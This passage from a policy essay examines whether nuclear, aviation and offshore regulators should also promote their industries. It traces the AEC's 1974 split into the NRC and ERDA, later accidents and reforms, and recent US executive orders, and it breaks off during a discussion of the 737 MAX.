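Officials also work with their next job in mind. *The economics of career concerns, part II* models this motive in government agencies and finds that having several missions weakens officials' incentives, especially when outsiders are unsure which missions the agency is really pursuing. A safety official is particularly exposed to that uncertainty. If she spends an extra year on a review, outsiders cannot tell whether she was careful or slow, and an agency that also builds reactors will tend to assume she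 was slow. The paper also finds that specialisation strengthens officials' incentives, which favours giving safety staff their own organisation, where careful work can advance their careers.

Politicians also have career reasons to favour growth. A new plant brings jobs within a few years, while any accident will probably happen after they leave office. Biber takes seriously the possibility that Congress wanted the Forest Service to put timber first, whatever the 1960 law said. If so, the Service was doing what its overseers wanted, and the same may be true of the AEC. That possibility weakens the case for reorganisation, because elected politicians who want growth more than safety can press a separate regulator for growth too. Biber replies that Congress has often been dissatisfied with how agencies balance their goals and has tried to correct the balance.

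### Bad news and sunk money

A regulator that also promotes a technology has a reason to delay news of a hazard, as the AEC did with the emergency cooling tests, because the news would damage its own programme. Officials can easily justify such a delay by saying that the tests were crude, which may be true, and that a task force should report first. They can also avoid bad news altogether by funding research into other questions, so that nobody runs the experiment that might reveal a hazard.

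Money already spent adds to the pressure to continue, though in principle it should not affect the decision because nobody can recover it either way. Halting a project turns the spending into a visible loss that someone has to explain, while continuing leaves open the chance of success. An agency that chose the design and paid for the research would also have to admit its own mistake if it halted the project.

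Separating the two jobs solves only part of this problem. A regulator that never funded the project has less to defend, but if it approved construction, it too must explain why it refuses to let the plant run. In his dissent on the Michigan breeder, Justice Douglas warned about momentum from private companies' money, which would also put pressure on an independent regulator.

### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

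Besides creating the pressures above, which distort decisions, combining the jobs can reduce the evidence available to whoever decides. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why a decision-maker might learn more from two people who each argue one side than from one neutral investigator. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate and extend the argument in *Sequential Advocacy*.

Their model might apply to a government deciding whether to loosen a safety limit, tighten it or leave it alone. If investigators find evidence only for loosening or only for tightening, the government changes the limit accordingly. If they find both kinds of evidence, or neither, the limit stays the same. The government cannot verify how much effort investigators put into looking for evidence, and it can base their rewards only on the final decision.

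Suppose the government pays a single investigator 4 if the limit changes and nothing if it stays the same. Each search takes him effort worth 1 and succeeds half the time. Once he has found evidence for loosening the limit, he can stop and collect 4. If he also looks for evidence of danger, he has an even chance of cancelling his first finding and losing the payment. His expected payment falls to 2, or 1 after subtracting his effort, so he stops. Paying him 4 for an unchanged limit as well would not help, because he could then collect the money without looking for anything.

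With two advocates, the government pays one of them 4 only if it loosens the limit, and the other 4 only if it tightens the limit. Each wins when she finds evidence and her opponent does not, which happens a quarter of the time if both search. Her expected payment is then 1, just enough to cover her effort, so both search, and the government hears both sides even though each advocate is biased. A combined agency that expects rewards for growth is like the single investigator. Once it has evidence that a design works, it has little reason to look for evidence that the design fails.

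Many governments already set budgets this way. Beniers and colleagues describe spending ministries making the case for more money before the finance ministry looks for reasons to cut the amount. They also show that advocacy has drawbacks. If one advocate finds evidence early, the other may give up, because the best she can now achieve is an unchanged limit. To keep her working, the government has to pay for that outcome too, and both advocates then earn more than they need to make their effort worthwhile. If the advocates take turns, the government can pay less, but the decision takes longer or rests on less evidence.

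Two of the model's assumptions fit a government's own technology poorly. The model assumes that the advocates cannot hide or forge evidence, but an agency with secrecy powers can hide a great deal. It also assumes that the decision-maker wants the right answer, but a cabinet that has staked its reputation on the industry may listen to both advocates and then follow the one it already agreed with.

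### When delay is worth its cost

Suppose a company wants to start up a plant that has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, an expected loss of $500 million. More testing would find and fix the fault but delay the plant, at a cost of $300 million. If these biases led the agency to license the plant without the testing, the public would be $200 million worse off on average.

An agency with two jobs might give a distant accident only 40% of its proper weight, for any of the reasons above. It then counts the expected loss as $200 million, compares that with $300 million, and issues the licence. Its officials could value lives and property fully and still make the same decision if they put the chance of an accident at 0.4% instead of 1%. In practice the bias may look like ordinary technical optimism, and the AEC's staff differed from its outside experts in roughly this way.

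Now suppose the chance of an accident is only 0.1%. The expected loss is $50 million, so spending $300 million to avoid it wastes $250 million. An agency whose overseers judge it only on accidents will still delay the plant, because the agency suffers if the plant fails and loses nothing if the plant opens late.

| Chance of accident | Expected loss | Better choice for the public | Agency that gives accidents 40% weight | Agency judged only on accidents |
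|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 million | License now | Licenses | Delays |
| 1% | $500 million | Delay | Licenses | Delays |
| 2% | $1 billion | Delay | Delays | Delays |

Delay is worth its cost when the chance of an accident is above 0.6%. The agency with two jobs wrongly skips the delay when the chance is between 0.6% and 1.5%, and the single-purpose agency wrongly imposes it whenever the chance is below 0.6%. Which agency does more harm depends on how many applications fall in each range. If most designs are very safe, the single-purpose agency will make more mistakes. Each of them costs at most $300 million, while a mistake by the agency with two jobs can cost nearly $450 million. But the single-purpose agency can repeat its mistake by asking for another test after the first, since it has no reason of its own to stop.

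The result also depends on how much the delay reduces the risk. If more testing would only halve the 1% chance, it would prevent $250 million in expected harm at a cost of $300 million, and the agency should issue the licence at once. An agency that never counts the cost of delay has no reason to ask how much the testing would reduce the risk.

The main objection to separating the two roles is that a regulator whose only job is safety can ignore what the public loses when a useful technology arrives late. Those losses are often as hard to see as prevented accidents.

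There is also a theoretical case for combined mandates that does not depend on the harm from delay. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) presents a formal model in which competing missions blur an agency's priorities, but one agency can still do better than two when the tasks behind its goals need coordination. In the model, coordination matters most when the blurring does the most damage, so the agencies with the strongest reasons to split may also lose the most by splitting. Biber gives the example of public land, where separate agencies for logging, mining and recreation would have to negotiate over the same hillside. A body set up to settle their disputes would then have several goals of its own.

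Linked goals cause trouble inside one organisation too. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (2009) finds that organisations pursuing many goals can get stuck with the status quo, and that the problem grows as their activities depend more on one another. Giving people only some of the goals can guide them better than giving them all. An empirical study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), finds that US agencies with more programmes tend to perform worse. Interdependence therefore makes two jobs harder to combine and also harder to separate, and we cannot tell from theory which effect is larger in a particular industry.

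### Who should weigh the two sides

Defenders of separation reply that the regulator doesn't have to weigh everything. In the invented case, a safety agency could publish its estimate of $500 million, a development agency could publish its own of $300 million, and someone accountable to voters could choose. That person might still give the accident only 40% weight, but critics could see that. When one agency does all the weighing, outsiders may see only its conclusion that the risk is acceptable.

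A legislature can make the choice itself. Biber gives the example of the Wilderness Act of 1964, in which Congress took the power to create or abolish wilderness areas away from the Forest Service and other agencies. Critics had doubted that the Service was balancing timber and wilderness fairly. Congress has since had to pass dozens of laws to add areas or change the rules for them. It could not pass a law for every reactor, let alone for every change to a reactor.

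A president or cabinet can act faster. In the United States the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's staff, reviews agencies' regulations for economic efficiency. Such a reviewer could stop the single-purpose regulator from spending $300 million to save $50 million. Biber notes that this review takes up a president's limited time and attention. If the president wants the industry to grow, the review also brings back the original problem, because the regulator's decisions then depend on an office that shares that aim. The reply therefore works best when the reviewer must publish its reasons.

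Courts can force an agency to consider a goal it would prefer to ignore, as one did to the AEC in Calvert Cliffs. Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about projects that might wipe out a species, and private citizens can sue to enforce that duty. But courts are better at finding that an agency left something out than at deciding how much weight it should get. The Supreme Court has held that the National Environmental Policy Act, the law at issue in Calvert Cliffs, requires agencies to follow a process but does not dictate the result. A judge could order the invented safety agency to consider the $300 million and might still have to accept its decision to delay.

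A legislature could also require the safety regulator to count the losses from delay without asking it to help the industry grow. This would correct the mistake at 0.1% without giving the regulator projects of its own to defend. The two kinds of loss would still not be equally visible, so the regulator might still overreact after an accident and relax too much after a long quiet period.

### What real cases could confirm or refute

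If combined agencies neglect safety because they are rewarded for measurable work, the neglect should be worst where accidents are rare and output is easy to count. They should protect safety better in industries with regular minor incidents, because those incidents make safety partly measurable. If they did equally well or equally badly in both kinds of industry, that would count against this explanation.

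If budget and culture explain the neglect, an agency should become stricter as it gives safety more money, staff and status, even without a split. If agencies became stricter only after a formal split, that would count against this explanation and in favour of structural separation. If the neglect reflects what politicians want, a split should change little while the same politicians control both agencies, and a new president or minister should be able to change a regulator's behaviour without reorganising it.

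If the theory of advocates is right, splitting promotion and regulation between two bodies should lead to more unfavourable test results reaching the public, and sooner, and to officials disagreeing more openly. If single-purpose regulators ignore the harm caused by delay, approvals should take longer after a split without a matching fall in serious incidents.

Counting major accidents before and after a split will rarely settle these questions, because such accidents are too infrequent and governments often reorganise a regulator after a scandal, when public attention would have made it more careful anyway. Staffing, inspection findings, approval times and the handling of bad news provide more evidence, especially when compared with those of similar agencies that kept both jobs.

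## Why was the Commission split in 1974, and has the split held?

Congress first considered splitting the AEC after the dispute over the Michigan breeder, but in 1957 the Joint Committee's staff advised Senator Anderson against it because there were too few qualified regulators. The concern was reasonable at the time, since almost everyone who understood reactors worked for the AEC, its contractors or companies that hoped to sell reactors. But the staff did not say how to judge when the shortage had ended, and Congress did not split the AEC until 1974.

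In 1961 the AEC tried functional separation. It moved the regulatory staff from the general manager, who ran the development and weapons work, to a director of regulation who reported directly to the commissioners. The same five commissioners still headed both sides. The Senate Committee on Government Operations observed in 1974 that their development work outweighed their regulatory work many times over in money, staff and facilities. They relied on the director for daily supervision because development took up so much of their time.

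In his "referee" speech of October 1971, Schlesinger argued that the AEC had been right to promote and protect nuclear power while the industry was getting started, but should stop now that the industry was "rapidly approaching mature growth" and needed a safe product and the public's confidence. This reasoning supports a dual mandate only while an industry is young. It leaves open who decides when the industry has matured, though an agency that has spent two decades building it is poorly placed to judge.

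The speech did not end the AEC's troubles. One critic likened its two roles, promoting and regulating nuclear power, to letting a fox guard a henhouse. Walker and Wellock describe how the AEC announced a plan in 1970 to bury highly radioactive waste in an abandoned salt mine near Lyons, Kansas, without having thoroughly studied the geology or groundwater. The state geologist and other scientists objected, and the plan collapsed in 1972 when their concerns proved well founded.

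### Two motives for one law

President Nixon's first plan for reorganising energy policy, in 1971, would have moved policy and funding for the AEC's research into a new Department of Natural Resources and left the rest of the AEC, including its regulators, intact. His second plan, in June 1973, would have merged the AEC's laboratories, reactor development and weapons work into an Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which would also work on coal, oil and solar power. The licensing and inspection staff would get their own commission. The split was therefore partly a by-product of a plan to produce more energy.

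The Arab oil embargo of autumn 1973 made the plan urgent. On 7 November Nixon asked Congress on national television to consider ERDA separately from the rest of his reorganisation and pass it that session. Walker and Wellock write that he wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster. Critics of nuclear power wanted regulators who did not answer to reactor developers, while the White House and the industry wanted regulators who could focus on licence applications.

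At the Senate committee's hearings, administration witnesses stressed the need for speed. Environmental and citizen groups, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Friends of the Earth, also testified. Representatives of such groups feared that ERDA would favour nuclear power over other energy sources, and they wanted the new regulator to have adequate powers. The committee recalled the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, to answer them, and then approved an amended bill by ten votes to none. The House approved the final version by 372 votes to 1, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 93rd Congress > House > Vote 976*. The bill could pass by such a margin because its supporters did not have to agree on whether the new regulator should be stricter or quicker. With enough staff it might have been both, but a reviewer who finds a new problem has to choose between investigating it fully and finishing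 on time.

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The White House file sent to him with the bill, *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), includes a draft signing statement. The statement opens with the nation's energy needs and sets out eight missions for ERDA before giving any reasons for an independent regulator.

### What moved, and how much

The Act abolished the AEC and transferred its licensing and related regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Nearly everything else went to ERDA, including the weapons plants, the naval reactor programme and the uranium enrichment plants. ERDA also took over smaller research programmes from other departments. The Senate committee published these estimates for fiscal year 1975.

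| Where ERDA's resources came from | Budget ($ million) | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | 3,779 | 5,988 |
| Department of the Interior (mostly coal and other fossil fuels) | 372 | 1,106 |
| National Science Foundation (solar and geothermal) | 37 | 13 |
| Total | 4,188 | 7,107 |

About 85,000 contract workers in the AEC's laboratories and factories also moved to ERDA. Because about 90% of ERDA's money came from the AEC, the committee feared that nuclear power would dominate an agency meant to develop every source of energy. It wrote into the bill that no technology should receive "unwarranted priority". In the final Act, House and Senate negotiators replaced this with an instruction to develop all possible sources "consistent with warranted priorities".

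The committee planned for the regulator to have 1,923 staff and an operating budget of $125.4 million, up from 1,400 staff and $54.4 million for regulation in the AEC's last full year. The real budget increase was smaller, because $53 million of the new budget was for safety research, most of which the AEC's development side had previously managed. Equipment and outstanding orders brought the total to about $140 million, the figure the budget office gave Ford. ERDA's budget was thirty times as large. The committee estimated that having two agencies would add only about $4 million a year in net costs.

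### Why the Senate committee wanted more than a new name

Nixon's bill would have renamed the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission, kept its regulatory division unchanged and transferred the sitting commissioners without a new Senate vote. The committee thought this would perpetuate the old system. It required every commissioner, including those already on the AEC, to win Senate confirmation for the new job because the mission had changed. It also wanted members from both parties and expertise in reactor safety, health science and environmental science.

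The committee cared most about research. Fifty-four managers on the AEC's development side ran the safety research for its regulators, hiring contractors who worked mostly in the AEC's own laboratories. The officials developing the breeder reactor had cut research on ordinary reactors to pay for it. Nixon's bill would have left the new regulator dependent on ERDA's staff and on contractors, able to judge only the experiments that others chose to run. The committee insisted that the regulator have its own research office, so that for the first time its evidence would not depend on the programmes that promoted the industry.

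The NRC's researchers would still need ERDA's laboratories, because only ERDA had the test reactors. The committee therefore guaranteed the NRC access to ERDA's information and facilities, and the Act obliged ERDA to do research for the NRC on request, at the NRC's expense. Under the Act, the people who chose the research questions no longer worked for the agency that promoted nuclear power, but the people who ran the experiments still did.

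The committee also gave the regulator authority over ERDA's demonstration reactors, the first full plants of a new type. One of its arguments, which Nixon would have welcomed, was that regulators who had seen a new technology early would license the commercial versions faster.

The bill made it an offence for officers and employees of nuclear companies and their suppliers to hide a hazardous defect from the regulator, partly because an inspectorate of under 2,000 people could not watch every pump and weld. Forty-three reactors were then producing 6% of the country's electricity. The committee expected a thousand to produce 60% of it by 2000, but the actual figures that year were about 104 reactors and 20%.

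The committee also found competing jobs within the regulatory division. A recent internal AEC study had called the protection of bomb-grade material in private hands "entirely inadequate" to prevent theft, and one reason was that guarding it got lower priority than reactor safety. Both jobs were regulatory rather than promotional. The committee proposed a separate bureau for protecting the material, whose director would rank equally with the heads of reactor safety and research and have direct access to the commissioners.

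### What the final Act kept

House and Senate negotiators settled the final text in October. Some of the committee's ideas survived, but others did not.

| Matter | Nixon's bill | Senate committee's bill | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of regulator | Nuclear Energy Commission | Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Senate vote on sitting AEC commissioners | No | Yes | Yes |
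| Technical qualifications for commissioners | No | Yes, for new members | No |
| Own research office | No | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for hiding a defect | None | Civil and criminal | Civil only, for directors and responsible officers |
| Deadline for telling the public of an abnormal event | None | 5 days | 15 days |
| Technical studies for citizens' groups in hearings | No | Yes | No |
| Management below the commissioners | One director of regulation | Three equal directors | Three directors and an executive director |

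Outsiders lost the most from the changes to the Senate bill, which would have let a citizens' group opposing a licence ask the regulator for relevant new studies and appeal to a court if it refused. The Act left out that right, so a group had to pay its own experts to challenge the company's. The new post of executive director restored a layer of management that the committee had removed, but the Act let the three directors go straight to the commissioners when they thought it necessary.

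Congress gave the NRC most of the usual protections of an independent regulator. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The president may remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The president also chooses the chairman, and may demote the chairman to ordinary commissioner at any time. A 1978 amendment made it easier for the NRC to learn of problems by protecting workers at nuclear companies from dismissal for taking part in its proceedings (*House Conf. Rep. No. 95-1796*, 1978).

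The Act ended the dual mandate for commercial power but left it in place for much of ERDA's own work. The NRC could license ERDA's demonstration reactors and certain stores for highly radioactive waste, but not its weapons plants, research reactors or other sites. At those sites ERDA would both do the work and judge its safety, as the AEC had done. The committee knew this and called for an assistant administrator who would inspect all of ERDA, to keep the two functions separate within the agency.

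### Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island

Two months after the NRC opened, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lighted candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation on the control cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. The AEC had relied on backup systems, but the cables for several of them ran through the same space, so one fire could disable them together. Because the plant dated from the AEC's time, the accident is weak evidence of how well the NRC regulated. The NRC's response is better evidence, as it took until 1980 to issue detailed rules on fire protection.

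The NRC also inherited the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the AEC had commissioned in 1972 to estimate the chance of a severe accident. The final version, published in October 1975, concluded that nuclear power was far less risky than fires, dam failures or air crashes. Specialists inside and outside the NRC complained that the data did not support this comparison, which appeared in the report's summary. In January 1979 the commissioners withdrew their full endorsement of the summary. The AEC would probably not have done this in 1971, when it was seeking money for the breeder reactor, but the NRC still took more than three years to do it.

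On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The instruments did not clearly show the operators the leak. The emergency cooling system, which had been much disputed in the AEC's last years, started as designed, but the operators cut its flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and fewer than 20 of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. But at the time officials contradicted one another about the danger, and about 144,000 people left their homes.

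For years regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but this accident began with a small fault that people made worse. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and its core survived. Walker and Wellock acknowledge that similar malfunctions had occurred elsewhere and that nobody had gathered the information and passed it on.

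President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its report of October 1979 found evidence that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the practices of the four-year-old NRC, and that the agency had sometimes erred on the side of the industry's convenience. It also found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it had neglected the safety of those already running. It concluded that the agency, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

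The NRC's problems after the split have two possible explanations, which call for different remedies. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff almost intact, and their habits came with them, which would explain why a promotional outlook survived. But licensing crowded out learning from experience for a reason unrelated to promotion. Licences were easy to count, and utilities and politicians complained when they were late, while nobody outside the agency was counting valves that stuck without doing harm. Removing reactor development from the agency's duties had not changed this.

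The Kemeny Commission thought that five equal commissioners gave the NRC no clear direction. It recommended replacing them with a single administrator, who would serve a long term but whom the president could dismiss at will. Carter kept the commission and strengthened the chairman's powers in 1980. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, tightened operator training, placed at least two resident inspectors at each site and set up an office to review reports from working plants. These reforms followed the Three Mile Island accident rather than a reorganisation, so they support the view that a regulator can change without being restructured. Nobody can say whether the AEC would have made them while it was still developing reactors.

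### The Department of Energy regulates itself

ERDA lasted less than three years. In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee and merged ERDA with other energy agencies into the Department of Energy, which opened that October. The department inherited the weapons sites and the job of overseeing their safety. The split put one half of the AEC's work under an outside regulator and left the other half without one, which allows a rough comparison of the two arrangements.

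The record on the weapons side was poor. In 1984 a federal court had to rule that the hazardous waste law applied to the department's Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. Around the same time, people living near the Fernald uranium plant in Ohio learned that it had been releasing uranium dust. In June 1989 agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for warheads. Its contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. The department's estimate of the cost of cleaning up all its sites has since passed $500 billion.

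Not all of this is due to self-regulation. Much of the contamination dates from the 1940s and 1950s, when wartime haste and secrecy were at their height. Making plutonium is also dirtier than running a power reactor, and the arms build-up of the 1980s strained old factories. But the department changed its practices mainly when courts, state governments or criminal investigators gained power over it. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent panel that inspects the weapons sites and publishes recommendations. The energy secretary must respond to them but may reject them, so the board does not regulate in the sense used here.

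In 1995 an advisory committee to the department recommended that outside bodies regulate safety at nearly all of its nuclear sites. The department ran trials with the NRC at a few of them and then dropped the idea. Its officials made a serious case that the sites were old and varied, that upgrading them to meet commercial licensing rules would cost a great deal, and that few people outside the department both understood weapons work and held the clearances to inspect it. The Joint Committee's staff had made much the same point about reactors in 1957.

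### Did the NRC become too slow?

The opposite complaint is that an agency with no duty to build anything has made building nearly impossible. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 makes this case by comparing two periods. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies went on to complete. Of those the NRC has authorised since 1978, only two have entered commercial operation. More recently, NuScale, an Oregon company with a small, fairly conventional reactor, applied for design approval at the end of 2016 and received final certification in early 2023, after spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The NRC charges applicants by the hour for its reviews, so a small company pays more the longer a review takes, and can run out of money before it gets an answer.

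The figures in the order do not show that the NRC caused the decline. Reviews had already lengthened under the AEC in the late 1960s, when the agency had strong reasons to approve plants quickly. Utilities stopped ordering plants in 1978, a year before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and building costs rose. The NRC gave full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the nine years after August 1980. Some of the longest disputes of that period, over the Shoreham plant in New York and Seabrook in New Hampshire, centred on state governments' refusal to take part in evacuation planning.

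The best evidence comes from the years when companies had permission to build reactors but mostly did not. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed fourteen large new reactors. Companies completed two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, more than a decade after getting the licence and at a cost of over $30 billion. They abandoned two half-built reactors in South Carolina and never started the others. Faster regulation would not have rescued those projects, though it might have helped the smaller companies that came later.

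The NRC has not always leaned towards caution. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, describes the agency's "near-death experience" in the 1990s. In 1998 the senator who controlled its budget threatened deep cuts unless it became less burdensome. The NRC responded with a simpler inspection system and quicker reviews for companies that wanted to run old plants for longer. In 2000 Calvert Cliffs, whose opponents had defeated the AEC in court in 1971, became the first plant to have its licence renewed. Utilities welcomed these changes, and plants ran more of the time.

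There was a warning two years later at Davis-Besse, the plant that had foreshadowed Three Mile Island. NRC staff suspected that cracks might be forming in the reactor's lid and considered ordering the plant to shut down by the end of 2001, but they let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely to limit the company's costs. No law required the staff to promote nuclear power, but they still weighed a known cost against an uncertain danger, as Commissioner Vance had done with the Michigan breeder in 1956.

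### The ADVANCE Act and Executive Order 14300

In 2024 both parties in Congress decided that the NRC should consider the harm caused by delay. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed that July, cut fees for companies applying to license new types of reactor, made it easier for the NRC to hire specialists and ordered it to rewrite its mission statement. The new statement had to say that the agency would regulate efficiently and would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The Senate passed the bill by 88 votes to 2.

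The change is close to the line between weighing the benefits of nuclear technology and promoting it. A regulator can consider the harm caused by delay without wanting more reactors. But the mission statement that the commissioners adopted in January 2025 includes "enabling" the use and deployment of nuclear technology. An official who takes that word seriously could treat deployment as a goal in itself.

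Executive Order 14300 goes further. It criticises the NRC for trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks instead of "efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy", the job Congress took away from the regulator in 1974. The order aims to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. It directs the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. It also directs the agency to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, carries some risk.

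Supporters have several good arguments for the order. With a deadline, reviewers have to settle which questions matter, and a company can tell its investors when it will have an answer. Coal and gas plants, which run when reactors don't, cause deaths from air pollution that a nuclear regulator is never blamed for. Some radiation specialists think that the rule on small doses exaggerates the danger, and that plants spend heavily to avoid exposures too low to measure. Faster reviews also seem possible. In December 2025 the NRC's staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, instead of the 27 originally scheduled.

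Longstreth and colleagues, who trace five decades of attempts to reform the NRC, agree that the current changes are producing real gains in efficiency. They want lower licensing fees, simpler environmental reviews and more staff. But they warn that further changes could undermine public confidence, regulatory consistency and the NRC's independence, which they consider essential to past nuclear growth. On that view, a regulator that became a promoter again would hurt the industry, as the AEC did when distrust of it spread to nuclear power. But a company applying for a license today gains from a quick decision, while the harm from lost confidence falls on the whole industry years later.

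### Reactors that the NRC does not license

On the same day in May 2025, Trump signed another order that had the Department of Energy authorise privately developed test reactors, including some outside its national laboratories. The aim was to have at least three of them sustain a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. The companies pay their own costs, but the department approves the reactors' safety under its own powers, and the reactors need no NRC licence.

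The 1974 Act gave the NRC authority over the Energy Department's reactors when they supply an electric utility, or when they operate to demonstrate that a design is suitable "for commercial application". The administration treats the new reactors as research reactors, which the department has always been free to build. Supporters note that the department and its predecessors have run dozens of test reactors in Idaho since the 1950s, and argue that engineers learn more from a small working reactor than from years of paperwork. Critics reply that a company that builds a reactor in order to sell copies is demonstrating a commercial design, even if the reactor is called a research reactor.

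The department is now both promoting these reactors to a deadline and judging their safety, which was the AEC's position at Lagoona Beach. In January 2026 the broadcaster NPR reported that the department had removed hundreds of pages from its internal safety and security orders for the programme without publishing the changes. Shorter rules may be adequate for a very small reactor, but outsiders could not check whether these were. Executive Order 14300 also requires the NRC to create a quick route for designs that the energy or defence department has tested, and not to revisit risks that those departments have already dealt with. The NRC would then have to rely on the developers' findings again, which the Senate committee had tried to prevent in 1974 by giving the regulator its own researchers.

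### Can the president dismiss the regulators?

In June 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the NRC, without giving any of the reasons that the 1974 Act requires. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are rowing in the same direction. Earlier that year, Trump ordered independent agencies to send their important draft rules to the White House for review.

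Supporters of such dismissals rely on the Constitution, which gives the executive power to the president. They argue that voters who dislike how a regulator behaves should be able to hold an elected official responsible, which they can't do if the president has no control over the regulator's leaders. An agency that can delay a national energy programme for years makes political as well as engineering choices. Critics answer that Congress, which voters also elect, wrote the limits on removal into law. They also argue that fixed terms let a commissioner deliver an unwelcome finding without losing her job.

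The Supreme Court upheld limits on a president's power to dismiss commissioners in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a case about the Federal Trade Commission. In 2020 it refused to extend them to an agency with a single head. In May 2025 it let Trump's dismissals of members of two labour and employment boards stand while their lawsuits continued. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, which it heard in December 2025, the administration asked it to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. Without that precedent, the removal clause in the 1974 Act could hardly bind a president.

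Letting a president dismiss nuclear regulators at will need not make regulation lax. The Kemeny Commission wanted the single administrator it proposed to serve on those terms, because a president could then remove someone who was failing to keep reactors safe. But the effect depends on what the president wants. A president can also use the power to remove a commissioner who asks for another year of tests, and the president who now holds it has ordered the country to quadruple its nuclear capacity.

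## Did separation work for aviation, offshore oil and Japanese nuclear power?

Congress took the promotion of nuclear power away from its regulator in 1974, but similar combinations of promotion and regulation remained elsewhere. Three later disasters discredited them: an airliner crash in Florida in 1996, an oil well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 and the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. The reforms that followed varied widely. Congress reworded the aviation regulator's duties, the US Interior Department divided its offshore agency into bureaus under the same secretary, and Japan set up a new nuclear regulator outside the ministry that had housed the old one.

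### Aviation: a change of wording

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 followed a series of mid-air collisions, including one over the Grand Canyon that killed 128 people. The act created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sets safety rules for aircraft and airlines and runs air traffic control. According to FLYING's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*, Congress told the agency to regulate air commerce so as to promote its development and safety, and to promote and develop civil aeronautics.

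Aviation had some protections that nuclear power lacked. In 1967 Congress gave accident investigation to a separate National Transportation Safety Board, which it made fully independent in 1975. The board cannot issue rules, but it publishes its findings, and the FAA has to respond to its recommendations. Pilots did not trust the FAA with reports of their own mistakes, so in 1976 NASA began collecting those reports in confidence.

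On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A contractor had packed old oxygen generators, which become extremely hot when triggered, and the airline had loaded them into a cargo hold with no smoke detectors or fire extinguishers. The safety board blamed the contractor, the airline and the FAA. After a fire in a similar hold in 1988, it had urged the FAA to require detectors and extinguishers, and the FAA had refused because it judged that the cost would exceed the benefit. A regulator with no duty to promote aviation might have made the same calculation. But three months before the crash, FAA staff had drafted a memo suggesting that the agency consider making ValuJet requalify for its operating certificate. After the crash, the FAA's head still assured the public that the airline was safe, but the agency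 grounded it in June.

Congress responded that October with the Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996, which put safety first among the FAA's priorities but kept the agency head's duty to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics". This was a smaller change than the voters' guide Vote Smart describes in *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996*, which says the Act removed the FAA's functions related to promoting the airline industry and left it responsible only for safety. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text said they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions, only to deal with a public perception of conflict. In 1998 the FAA ordered airlines to fit detectors and extinguishers, but it kept the same offices and much the same relationship with the industry.

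As part of that relationship, the law lets the FAA appoint a manufacturer's own employees to approve designs on its behalf, because no government employs enough engineers to check every calculation behind a new airliner. At first the FAA chose these employees itself and they reported to its engineers. Under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the FAA authorises the company as a whole, and the company's managers select and supervise the staff who do the checking. The FAA decides which parts of a new design to examine itself and leaves the rest to the company. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees working under this arrangement.

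The MAX was an update of a 1960s design. Its engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and the pilots' manual did not mention it. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed the following March, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading made the software repeatedly force the nose down.

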